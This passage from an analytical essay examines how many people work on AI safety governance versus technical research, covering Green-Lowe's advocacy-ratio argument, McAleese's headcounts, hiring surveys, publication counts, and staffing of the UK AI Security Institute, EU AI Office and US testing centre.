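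Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names. He said that some organisations working on catastrophic AI risks prefer to look like ordinary think tanks, and he feared that a public list would distract people from his argument. He offered to show the list to people he trusted, and said that anyone could rebuild it from public sources in a few hours, but nobody appears to have done so. The head of a French think tank still used Green-Lowe's figure when making a similar case for advocacy in mid-2026.

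He also had an interest in the result. Most of the large AI safety funders had turned CAIP down, the first post in the series was partly an appeal for donations, and CAIP later closed for lack of money. Still, McAleese's 2025 table, compiled for a different purpose, shows a similar pattern. Excluding government bodies, its non-technical organisations have about four people outside advocacy groups for every person in one. The comparison is rough because McAleese classified whole organisations and his table covers the world.

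### The argument from staffing ratios

Green-Lowe thinks the lopsided ratio of governance researchers to advocates is a problem because he believes research changes laws mainly by making advocates more effective, and so each researcher is more useful when there are more advocates to help. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A crew of 1,000 builders can easily keep one surveyor busy, but a crew of two would build more houses if the surveyor learned carpentry.

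A simple formula, which is not Green-Lowe's own, makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose there are A advocates and R researchers, and each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction r:

total output = A × (1 + rR)

One more advocate then adds 1 + rR to the total, and one more researcher adds rA. If each researcher makes advocates 1 per cent more effective, Green-Lowe's figures imply that another advocate adds 3.0 units and another researcher 0.56, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio is smaller if research is more useful than this, but it can never fall below 3.6, the number of researchers per advocate.

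Green-Lowe also ranks work by its distance from the decisions that constrain AI companies. Legislators and regulators, who make those decisions, are at level 0, and the advocates who try to persuade them are at level 1. People who draft bills or run polls for the advocates are at level 2. Papers that comment on a proposal or suggest a new one are at level 3, and general theory is at level 4. His examples of level 4 include a RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction, which mostly recommends further research. He would like most of the field to work at level 1 and perhaps 10 or 20 per cent at level 2.

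The argument depends heavily on the assumption that research has an effect only through today's advocates. An official can read a paper on testing AI models and use it to write guidance without meeting a lobbyist, and the same paper may be useful in another country or five years later. With r at 1 per cent, one more researcher would be worth as much as one more advocate if about 300 people used the research instead of 56. Congress has 535 members and thousands of staff, so 300 is possible. But Green-Lowe's experience suggests that few of them read such work. In December 2024 he met people from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers.

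### Researchers who also advocate

Many researchers also talk to officials. To allow for this, Green-Lowe assumed that researchers spend 10 per cent of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as full-time advocates, who get more practice and have better contacts. This subtracts about 20 FTEs from research and adds the equivalent of 10 to advocacy, leaving roughly 180 researchers and 65 advocates.

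He called these assumptions generous, but he had no data on how researchers spend their time. The table shows how the ratio changes under other assumptions.

| Share of researchers' time spent on advocacy | Effectiveness per hour, compared with a full-time advocate | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| 10% | Half | 182 | 66 | 2.8 |
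| 25% | Half | 152 | 81 | 1.9 |
| 25% | Equal | 152 | 106 | 1.4 |

The two sides would be equal only if researchers spent 36 per cent of their time on advocacy, assuming they were as good at it as the professionals, or 48 per cent if they were half as good. That seems unlikely across the whole field, though a ratio of two to one is quite possible.

Private advice is especially hard to measure because conversations with officials seldom appear on a website, even at institutes such as LawAI that regularly advise governments. Green-Lowe says he withheld the list because some organisations keep a low profile. Those organisations' advice is probably also the hardest to see. He doubts that much private advice has an effect, and suggests that researchers ask themselves which officials they have talked to in the past month and whether any promised to do something differently as a result.

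Some work also fits neither category. One reader gave Green-Lowe the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that US Vice President JD Vance read. The reader argued that the research behind it, which took most of the effort, was essential to its success. Green-Lowe considered the main text an advocacy document, with the research on secondary pages for anyone who wanted to check it. Counted by job title, most of the hours spent on *AI 2027* would probably have been research.

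### Whether there is enough to advocate

Another objection is that advocates need sound proposals before they can promote them. A commenter on *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat* said they increasingly met policymakers who understood the problem at least a little but were unsure what to do about it. More persuasion would not help those policymakers much without a workable proposal.

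Green-Lowe replies to this and similar objections in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post in his series. He accepts that a new field needs abstract research but thinks AI governance is past that stage. He thinks several modest measures, including audits, insurance requirements and whistleblower protection, would clearly do more good than harm. All of them would make a company consult someone else before releasing a very expensive model. He estimates that the strict version CAIP favoured would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

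His next post weakens this reply somewhat. It lists "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody has worked out in detail and nobody is promoting. If there are many of them, governance has enough ideas but lacks people who can turn them into the text of a bill. Those people would probably count as researchers in Green-Lowe's figures, so a simple shift from research to advocacy could make the shortage worse.

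### Whether advocacy can backfire

Poorly prepared advocacy can also do harm. One reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that advocates had already made AI safety more partisan by taking technical proposals to the Biden administration. The administration adopted some of them, and the reader thought this alone was enough to turn Republicans against ideas they had been fairly neutral about. If the reader is right, the damage came from the advocacy's success, and more tact would not have prevented it.

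Green-Lowe thought Republican opposition was weak and could be overcome, but he agreed that it had been careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. He recommends that advocates insist on sponsors from both parties and that their organisations hire people from both. He thinks about four hours of training per person is enough to remove most partisan habits of speech. The reader pointed out that executive action had appealed to people who thought time was short and did not expect Congress to act soon. Waiting for both parties avoids the risk of relying on one but causes delay, and Green-Lowe thinks there is very little time.

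CAIP's history gives some reason to doubt that advocacy can expand as quickly as he would like. He wants donors to double or triple the budgets of existing groups, pay headhunters and train new advocates. CAIP took all of 2024 to hire its ten-person team, which he blames on a limited and uncertain budget. After it closed, a former employee reported that several people thought its most serious mistake was hiring too quickly, which left some staff in jobs that did not suit them.

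Retraining researchers may not be easy either. Another reader of the fourth post observed that few people have a talent for both AI research and political persuasion. The reader was thinking of technical research and, after reading more of the series, came to agree with Green-Lowe. But the point also applies to governance research, and Green-Lowe partly concedes it when he writes that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, unlike most people who choose research. An organisation that wants more advocates may do better to recruit people from politics and teach them about AI.

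### The skills that employers lack

Employers' accounts do not depend on Green-Lowe's count, and the shortages they describe do not follow his division between researchers and advocates. In 2023 Sam Clarke interviewed an unspecified "small number" of people hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and talked to two others about technical work for governance.

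All of them wanted people who could develop policy, which means working out in concrete terms what a government or an AI company should do. Demand was high because chances to influence policy had become more frequent. Few people could do the work, because it requires judging whether a policy would do good overall and knowing who in a particular institution would have to do what to carry it out. Think tanks and AI companies also wanted people to build support for a policy among those who would have to approve or implement it.

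Clarke heard that governance needed technical experts in fields such as computer hardware and information security. The scarcest were people who could take a vague question, such as how well AI training could work when spread across many sites, and turn it into one that research could answer. Some employers also found that junior researchers knew too little about how governments make policy and put too much effort into learning who was doing what in AI governance.

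These interviews are now mainly of historical interest, because they took place when governments were only beginning to pay attention to advanced AI. They support the "proposals first" objection more than Green-Lowe's view, since employers then had a greater shortage of people to develop policies than of people to promote them.

Respondents to later surveys put more weight on government experience. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) surveyed 38 people running organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. They said the hardest people to hire included those with policy experience, chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who already knew the field.

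At the end of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most interviews concerned technical work, and MATS Research does not report how many concerned governance. For governance jobs, the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what powers they have, or how the work of Congress differs from that of the executive branch. People learn much of this only by working in or close to government, so interviewees recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks over fellows' independent policy projects.

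BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly describes the senior policy person employers want as someone who has worked directly with government, has a strong network there, and can turn technical research into clear memos. BlueDot talked to just over ten hiring managers across technical research, policy and communications, so only a few can have been describing policy jobs. BlueDot also trains newcomers to AI safety, and the post recommends its course.

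A late April 2026 review of the published evidence reached much the same conclusion, reporting demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge and for experienced political operators. But it adds little independent support. The reviewer, who had been in the field for four months, formally interviewed only five people, all senior operations staff, and based the claims about governance demand on unpublished data. The most comprehensive public source the reviewer could find on the subject was still Clarke's from 2023. The reviewer was less certain about governance than about any other kind of work.

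The later surveys all find that government experience is scarce, though some may have had the same respondents. They differ on how much a candidate needs. 80,000 Hours says one to three years is plenty, but the 2026 review's "experienced political operators" and BlueDot's policy leads sound considerably more senior. If a few years are enough, training programmes and junior government jobs could fill the gap fairly soon, but employers who need people with a decade of political work will have to recruit from outside the field.

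None of these surveys shows that advocates in particular are scarce. Many of the skills they list would be as useful for drafting a bill as for promoting it. The surveys also don't count vacancies, so they can't be used to estimate how many more advocates governance needs. MATS Research found that technical organisations lacked experienced staff too, with too few senior researchers to supervise the many juniors who wanted to join.

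## Which people belong in the count

Green-Lowe left government employees out of his count of American governance workers, while McAleese included three government bodies in his worldwide count. Both choices are reasonable, since Green-Lowe wanted to compare the people who study AI policy with the people who lobby for it, and McAleese wanted to measure the whole field. But technical research and governance grew at such similar rates after 2022 that a choice like this can change which one appears to have grown faster.

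### People the 2025 count missed

The Berkeley researcher who had corrected McAleese's figure for the Center for Human-Compatible AI also made the broadest objection to his 2025 count. The researcher said that McAleese had only counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many people who work on AI safety are not at one. Some work on it full-time without using the label. McAleese agreed that his count missed people outside these organisations, such as someone who thinks of themselves as a language model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category for such people, as he had in 2022.

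Conference papers suggest that a large and growing group of people work on AI safety without ties to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. One project used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 on AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such ties. In 2026 so far, 150 of the 954 safety papers the project could check had them. The project probably missed about 10 per cent of affiliations, which is far too few to change the trend.

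The number of safety papers at these conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, more than doubling every year. McAleese's technical headcount grew by 16 to 21 per cent a year, depending on the method. The number of researchers may have grown much more slowly than the number of papers, since a professor with one safety paper may spend most of the year on other work. Still, a headcount of safety organisations probably misses much of the recent growth in academic technical research.

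The governance count has a similar gap. Another reader pointed to a "gigantic literature" on AI governance in social science, and most of the people writing it presumably work in university departments rather than at the institutes McAleese listed.

The Berkeley researcher also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing from the technical list. Its only entry from a Chinese university is a team of ten at Peking University. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University finds authors from Chinese organisations on 12 per cent of English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Tsinghua University in Beijing published more of these articles than any other institution except Carnegie Mellon. If Chinese groups also made up 12 per cent of technical staff, the technical table would need about 70 more people. The non-technical table already includes four Chinese organisations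 with 35 people, or 7 per cent of its total, so the gap in the technical list probably makes technical research look smaller relative to governance than it is.

McAleese never published a precise rule for what to count. At his most specific, he told a reader that he had included organisations that focused on or contributed significantly to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks), along with non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The Berkeley researcher had asked for clearer criteria because they would settle whether to include university programmes in "responsible AI".

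A member of the Leverhulme Centre thought that only a quarter of its 25 people were relevant, and expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The member also asked why Google DeepMind had an entry for governance staff when other leading companies did not. McAleese promised to add more companies. His table on the Effective Altruism Forum lists ten governance people each at DeepMind and OpenAI, but none at Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

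### Organisations on both lists

Six organisations appear in both of McAleese's tables.

| Organisation | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Non-technical FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 20 |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 5 |
| MIRI | 0 (10 until 2024) | 5 |
| Total | 105 | 75 |

McAleese gave each organisation a separate number in each table, so he did not necessarily count anyone twice. The work of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, splits into research and advocacy. MIRI stopped its technical work and turned to advocacy. The UK institute is harder to divide, because much of its work is technical governance, which is technical work done to make rules workable.

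*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments need this kind of work. It compares AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with the technical tools available to carry them out. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must then notify the European Commission. In 2024 nobody could verify from outside whether a company was training such a model. One proposed solution was to build chips that would report or limit the number of calculations they performed.

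The Act also requires developers of these models to test them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but for many risks no tests existed. Reuel and colleagues therefore wanted more research on such tests and more technical staff in governments. Those staff would help decide which risks deserve attention, turn the general terms of a law into specific criteria, and check whether companies comply.

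An engineer who writes a test for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models is doing technical research, but the work also counts as governance if a regulator uses the test to decide whether a company may release a model. McAleese mostly classified people by method, not by how their work is used. His technical table includes 31 people at METR, 19 at Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests models, and 50 at the UK institute. Together they make up a sixth of technical FTEs in 2025, and all of them entered the table in 2023, so they account for a large part of technical growth since 2022. He was not entirely consistent, since most of Epoch AI's staff are in the non-technical table even though their analysis of trends in computing power is often highly technical.

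### Growth under different definitions

The table below shows how growth from 2022 to 2025 changes with the definition. The columns marked "fixed" use McAleese's 2025 staff numbers for both years, and those marked "2022 staff" use his 2022 numbers where they exist. All rates are annual.

| Who counts | Technical, fixed | Non-technical, fixed | Technical, 2022 staff | Non-technical, 2022 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
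| Everyone, as McAleese listed them | 16% | 18% | 21% | 34% |
| No government bodies | 13% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| All UK institute staff as technical | 18% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| METR, Apollo and all UK institute staff as governance | 9% | 26% | 14% | 42% |
| No advocacy groups | 16% | 16% | 21% | 32% |
| No government bodies or advocacy groups | 13% | 8% | 18% | 22% |

Even with the same staff numbers, which field grew faster depends on whether the count includes public bodies. Non-technical work grew by 66 per cent over the three years, but by only 37 per cent without the three government bodies. Technical research grew by 44 per cent without the UK institute. Reclassifying the UK institute's 25 non-technical staff as technical also puts technical research ahead.

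On the fixed figures, governance and technical research both grew by 12.8 per cent a year if the count includes only a quarter of the staff at the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, and excludes government bodies.

The 2022 staff numbers are less sensitive to the definition, and they show governance growing faster in every row. Technical research overtakes it only under a very strict definition combined with two corrections to the data. Without government bodies, advocacy groups or the Leverhulme Centre, and counting only researchers at GovAI, governance grew by 17 per cent a year and technical research by 18. The 2022 numbers are the better guide because they account for hiring at older organisations, and they suggest that governance grew faster under most plausible definitions.

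There is little reason to exclude public bodies when measuring governance capacity. The European AI Office has legal powers over AI companies under the EU's AI Act. The British and American bodies are not regulators, but their staff do governance work. Excluding public bodies makes more sense for a donor who wants to know whether independent institutes are growing.

### Safety staff inside AI companies

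McAleese judged company safety teams by their published research, so he could easily have missed staff who publish little. Olson's estimate of 373 safety staff covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together have more than 11,000 employees. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short web summary of Olson's column, puts about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

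Six months earlier, McAleese had estimated that only 25 people at OpenAI worked on safety, counting both technical and governance staff. OpenAI's safety staff is very unlikely to have grown eightfold in half a year, so the two estimates almost certainly cover different jobs. Mentat points out that "safety" can include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as well as alignment, policy and content moderation.

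If all 373 were technical researchers, McAleese's technical total would rise from 604 to 892, and technical researchers would outnumber non-technical staff by 1.8 to one instead of 1.2 to one. But if most of the extra people work on policy, they belong on the governance side, and if they moderate content, they probably belong on neither side. The growth rate is even less certain, because nobody made a similar estimate for 2022.

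### Compliance and privacy staff

By far the largest group missing from the safety headcounts is people at ordinary companies who make sure their employer uses AI legally and responsibly. At Mastercard, for example, a team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens the company's AI projects for risk, and a council of senior managers reviews any that might be high-risk. The team applies rules that limit how Mastercard uses AI, so its work is AI governance in the ordinary sense.

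IAPP, a professional association that began in privacy and now also covers AI governance, has more than 90,000 members and has awarded 100,000 certifications. Neither figure separates AI governance from privacy, and one person can hold several certificates. Even so, if one member in 184 worked full-time on AI governance, their number would match the total in McAleese's non-technical table.

The Mastercard example comes from *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which IAPP produced with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Its spring 2024 survey had more than 670 respondents in 45 countries, and 77 per cent of them said their organisation was working on AI governance. On average, they expected to need 9.8 people for this work over the following year. A few large companies raise that average, since four fifths of respondents gave a figure of ten or fewer.

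If every respondent came from a different organisation, those organisations alone would need about 6,600 people, more than 13 times McAleese's non-technical total. Even if each spent a tenth of their time on AI, that would be 660 FTEs. Organisations that answer an AI governance survey are probably unusually interested in the subject, but many thousands of companies did not take part.

Most of these people seem to have other duties. Half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and only 8 per cent of organisations were recruiting for a dedicated AI governance job. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* is also unclear about what the 9.8 figure means. It describes it as the number of people organisations expect to assign to the work, but elsewhere treats the same answers as a need for additional staff.

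*AI Governance Skills Framework* (Casovan, IAPP, September 2026), a more recent attempt to define the profession, found the work just as dispersed. It drew on annual surveys and on job advertisements from January to July 2026, and it sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Companies therefore have their own version of technical governance, and anyone doing a headcount would have to decide how to classify it.

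It is unclear whether this wider group is growing. Most corporate AI governance teams in the 2024 survey were small, and the survey gave no sign that they would grow much in 2025. ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and risk professionals, found that the median privacy team shrank from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026. Privacy teams are not AI governance teams, but they supply many of the people who do AI governance. Including corporate staff would therefore make governance far larger than technical safety research, but might not make it grow faster.

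### Academic publications

Publication counts can include academics missing from lists of institutes, but their totals also depend on definitions. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. In 2025 they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213.

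The model had to assign each paper to a single category, using definitions that Silva calls the study's main design decision. Safety meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Ethics covered harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. There was a separate category for research on the reliability of narrower systems, but none for governance. A paper on how to audit hiring software would therefore probably count as ethics, although many people would call it governance.

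ETO uses a much broader definition of safety than Silva and covers far more publications. It lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Silva found 2,182 safety papers over six years. Growth is also much slower under ETO's definition, with American output rising by 66 per cent over the period, while Silva's yearly number of safety papers rose almost fortyfold.

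*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) found 558 studies relevant to the Act and estimated that they made up about 7 per cent of all research on AI governance and regulation, which implies a total of about 8,000 studies. Governance research is therefore nearly four times as large as safety research by Silva's definition, but only a seventh as large by ETO's. The second comparison is fairer because both of its figures are broad, but neither measures how many people did the work.

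These studies define "governance" differently. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, and it treats alignment and model testing as areas of AI governance. By that definition, most technical safety researchers work in governance. The paper also found that companies gave policy and governance low priority in their research, so publication counts probably miss most of their policy staff.

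Conference papers are an especially poor way to find governance researchers. In the project that classified papers from three machine learning conferences, only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers were about policy and governance. Governance researchers more often publish in law and social science journals, or write reports for officials.

### Why most safety headcounts are narrow

McAleese and Hilton wanted to know how many people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe. A compliance officer who checks a bank's lending software for bias does useful work but has little effect on whether a developer releases a dangerous model. Most compliance officers also could not easily replace someone who drafts rules for the largest models, although a company lawyer who knows the EU's AI Act well might make a good regulator.

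A count that included compliance staff would also need to include their technical counterparts, the engineers who make ordinary AI products more reliable and secure. Counts of AI safety researchers usually leave these engineers out, so comparing all corporate AI governance staff with a few hundred specialists in alignment and interpretability would exaggerate governance's lead.

The case for a broader count is that laws depend on people inside companies to carry them out. This is clearest at the companies that build the largest models, where a compliance officer may have more influence over testing than an outside researcher does. Compliance officers at these companies belong in even a narrow count of governance staff.

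Silva objects more fundamentally that the narrow definition treats harm to some people as less important. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, and none makes it a central subject. Harms that affect society directly are mentioned in 11 per cent of safety papers, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Silva argues that racism against Black people is itself catastrophic, and that AI safety researchers exclude it because they take some people's well-being to stand for humanity's. Accepting this argument would mean counting many researchers who study discrimination and accountability, including some who were in the field well before 2020.

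The people on either side of this argument rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. This gives some practical support for counting them as separate fields. It also means that anyone who compiles a list with help from AI safety contacts, as McAleese did, will probably miss most of the people who work on governance from the ethics side.

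## Staff in government AI bodies

McAleese's 2025 tables put 135 people at three government bodies. Official documents and press reports suggest that the true number was over 400.

The three are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the European AI Office, and a small centre in the US Commerce Department that, like AISI, tests advanced AI models. The American centre opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".)

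Some published figures cover everyone at a body and others only certain units or professions, so the table keeps the two apart.

| Body | Date | All staff | Some units or roles only | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2023 | – | – | £100m to start |
| UK institute | May 2024 | – | Over 30 technical | – |
| UK institute | December 2024 | Over 150 | – | – |
| UK institute | August 2025 | About 250 | About 90 technical | – |
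| UK institute | 2026 | – | Over 100 technical | About $80m–$90m a year (implied) |
| EU office | May 2024 | Over 140 (planned) | – | €46.5m to start |
| EU office | December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | – |
| EU office | Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | – | – |
| EU office | Mid-2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | – |
| EU office | August 2026 | – | 71 in the safety and compliance units | – |
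| EU office | 2027 | – | About 40 more posts expected in those two units | – |
| US centre | 2026 | Perhaps 30 to 80 (estimate) | – | $10m, or about $15m with a loan |
| US centre | 2027 | – | – | $27m requested |

### The UK institute

In May 2024, when the British government announced that AISI would open an office in San Francisco, it said the institute had over 30 technical staff. By August 2025 it had about 90, and about 250 staff altogether, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article published that autumn in the AI policy publication Transformer. The technical staff had roughly tripled in fifteen months, a rate of about 140 per cent a year.

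Growth seems to have slowed since then. DSIT (2026), the annual report of the science ministry that runs AISI, reports over 100 technical staff for the year to March 2026. AISI's website still gave that figure in November 2026, next to a statement that AISI was growing quickly. But "over 100" could mean 101 or 140, so AISI may have hired more people than the unchanged figure suggests.

The other 160 or so people in the August 2025 total presumably include policy advisers, managers and operations staff, but the published figures do not break them down by job. This makes it hard to divide the institute's staff between technical research and governance.

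### The EU office

Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that May that the European Commission's AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work in June. But Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, put the number at about 85 in December in *Getting serious about AI rules*, and said that only about 30 of them worked specifically on implementing the Act.

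Voss was campaigning for more staff, and he chose a comparison that made the EU look especially weak. He said AISI, which then had over 150 people, had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI. He counted everyone at AISI, including support staff, but only part of the EU office. When all staff at both bodies are counted, AISI was about 1.8 times as large. His narrower comparison has some merit, though, because AISI works only on advanced AI and much of the EU office does not.

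The European AI Office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025, a figure that also appears on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. It planned to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. It probably missed that target, since Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported a total of over 140 in mid-2026, citing a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

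The office took about two years to reach the staff numbers planned for its opening, but it grew by about 40 per cent a year between December 2024 and mid-2026, a rate similar to GovAI's.

Only two of the office's six units deal mainly with rules and risks, one covering regulation and compliance and the other AI safety. The other four cover robotics, innovation and policy coordination, health, and AI for social good, and much of their work is promoting AI. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the regulation and safety units at 71 people around the start of August 2026, about half the office. If these are the jobs Voss meant when he counted 30, their number more than doubled in under twenty months.

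The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. Filling all of them would bring the total to 111, but Voss had wanted more than 200 by the end of 2025.

In autumn 2025 the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports its supervision of AI companies, but the staff numbers do not include them.

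### The US centre

The US centre does not appear to have published how many staff it has. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from mid-2026, reports that AISI has more than three times as many. If AISI still had about 250 staff, the US centre had at most about 80.

The centre's budget suggests a smaller number. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the year's funding to about $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, has estimated what a larger centre would cost. It allowed about $350,000 a year for each employee, added 10 per cent for other overheads, and then added 18 per cent for outside contracts and computing. The same assumptions give a rough idea of how many people the present budget can support:

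$15 million ÷ ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18) ≈ 33 people

IFP based its cost per person on a salary near the top of the ordinary civil service scale, even for administrative staff, so the number of staff could well be higher. These figures don't allow an estimate much more precise than 30 to 80.

Press reports also differ on how the centre's budget compares with AISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times as much as the centre. Most of the difference comes from the loan, which ABC News leaves out and Transformer includes. The ABC News comparison implies that AISI has about $80 million a year, and Transformer's implies just under $90 million.

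Those amounts are not directly comparable with the starting budgets in the table (£100 million for AISI and €46.5 million for the EU office) because it is unclear how many years the starting budgets had to cover.

The president's budget request for 2027 would give the US centre $27 million. IFP, which was arguing for more funding, thinks this would pay for basic testing and a small presence in international standards bodies. It estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Even that would only bring the centre roughly level with AISI.

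The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official said Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

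In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The centre still publishes some research, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped. The centre's page at NIST features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and NIST's news list has an item from August on its successor. The list also includes draft guidance on testing, open for comment until February 2027. The halt therefore seems to affect mainly the centre's findings about American models.

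The White House has taken a more direct role. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, staff at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press.

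Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a body can gain influence over policy while losing the independence that makes its test results credible.

### How far McAleese's guesses were off

The biggest discrepancy is at AISI. McAleese listed 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs there in September 2025, but a month earlier it had about 90 technical staff and 160 others. He may have left out support staff or people whose work he considered less relevant. But he counted everyone at GovAI, including its operations team, so leaving out similar staff at AISI would be inconsistent.

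His figure of 50 for the EU office looks much better. It is far below the office's total staff of over 125, but the two units that deal with rules and risks are closer to what he wanted to measure. A steady rise from Voss's 30 in December 2024 to 71 in August 2026 would give about 49 in September 2025.

He listed only 10 people for the US centre, all as non-technical. That number is too low if the centre has at least 30 staff, and they should be counted as technical because most of the centre's work is testing and measurement. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI.

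| Figures used for 2025 | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical per non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's tables | 604 | 489 | 1.2 |
| With AISI's own staff figures | 644 | 624 | 1.0 |
| Also counting the US centre as 33 technical staff | 677 | 614 | 1.1 |
| Also counting everyone at the EU office | 677 | 689 | 1.0 |

The corrections narrow the gap in staff numbers between the two fields, and non-technical work moves slightly ahead if the count includes the whole EU office. Including the whole office is hard to justify because it counts people who promote AI in health care as working to make AI safe. The AISI correction is easier to justify, though some of AISI's 160 other staff support the technical teams and could reasonably count as technical. Since all three bodies opened after the 2022 baseline, counting more of their staff also raises the growth rate.

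### Researchers in Britain, legal powers in Brussels

AISI's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements with companies, and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the developer and advise ministers, but it has no law to enforce and cannot order the company to fix the flaw or delay a release.

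Developers take AISI's work seriously. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the US centre found. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But this influence depends on the goodwill of companies and ministers, so a new government or a less cooperative developer could end it without any change in the law.

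The EU AI Office alone can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The rules took effect in August 2025, but the office gained its full powers to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now require a company to hand over information or give access to a model, and it can test the model itself and demand changes.

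A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with sales of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million, about thirteen times the office's starting budget. (The higher maximum of 7 per cent applies to AI practices that the Act bans outright.)

On 2 August the office gained the power to compel the world's largest AI companies to cooperate, but it didn't need to hire anyone to do so, and its headcount would not reflect the change. This is the clearest case of governance capacity growing without any growth in staff.

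The two bodies differ because the British government wanted expertise quickly, while the EU wanted to enforce a law. Britain freed AISI from many civil service constraints and let it recruit like a start-up, but has not yet passed a law for it to enforce. The EU passed its law and then had to staff an office through the Commission's ordinary recruitment, which has been slow. The office needs lawyers and investigators as well as engineers, because a decision to fine a large company has to survive a challenge in court.

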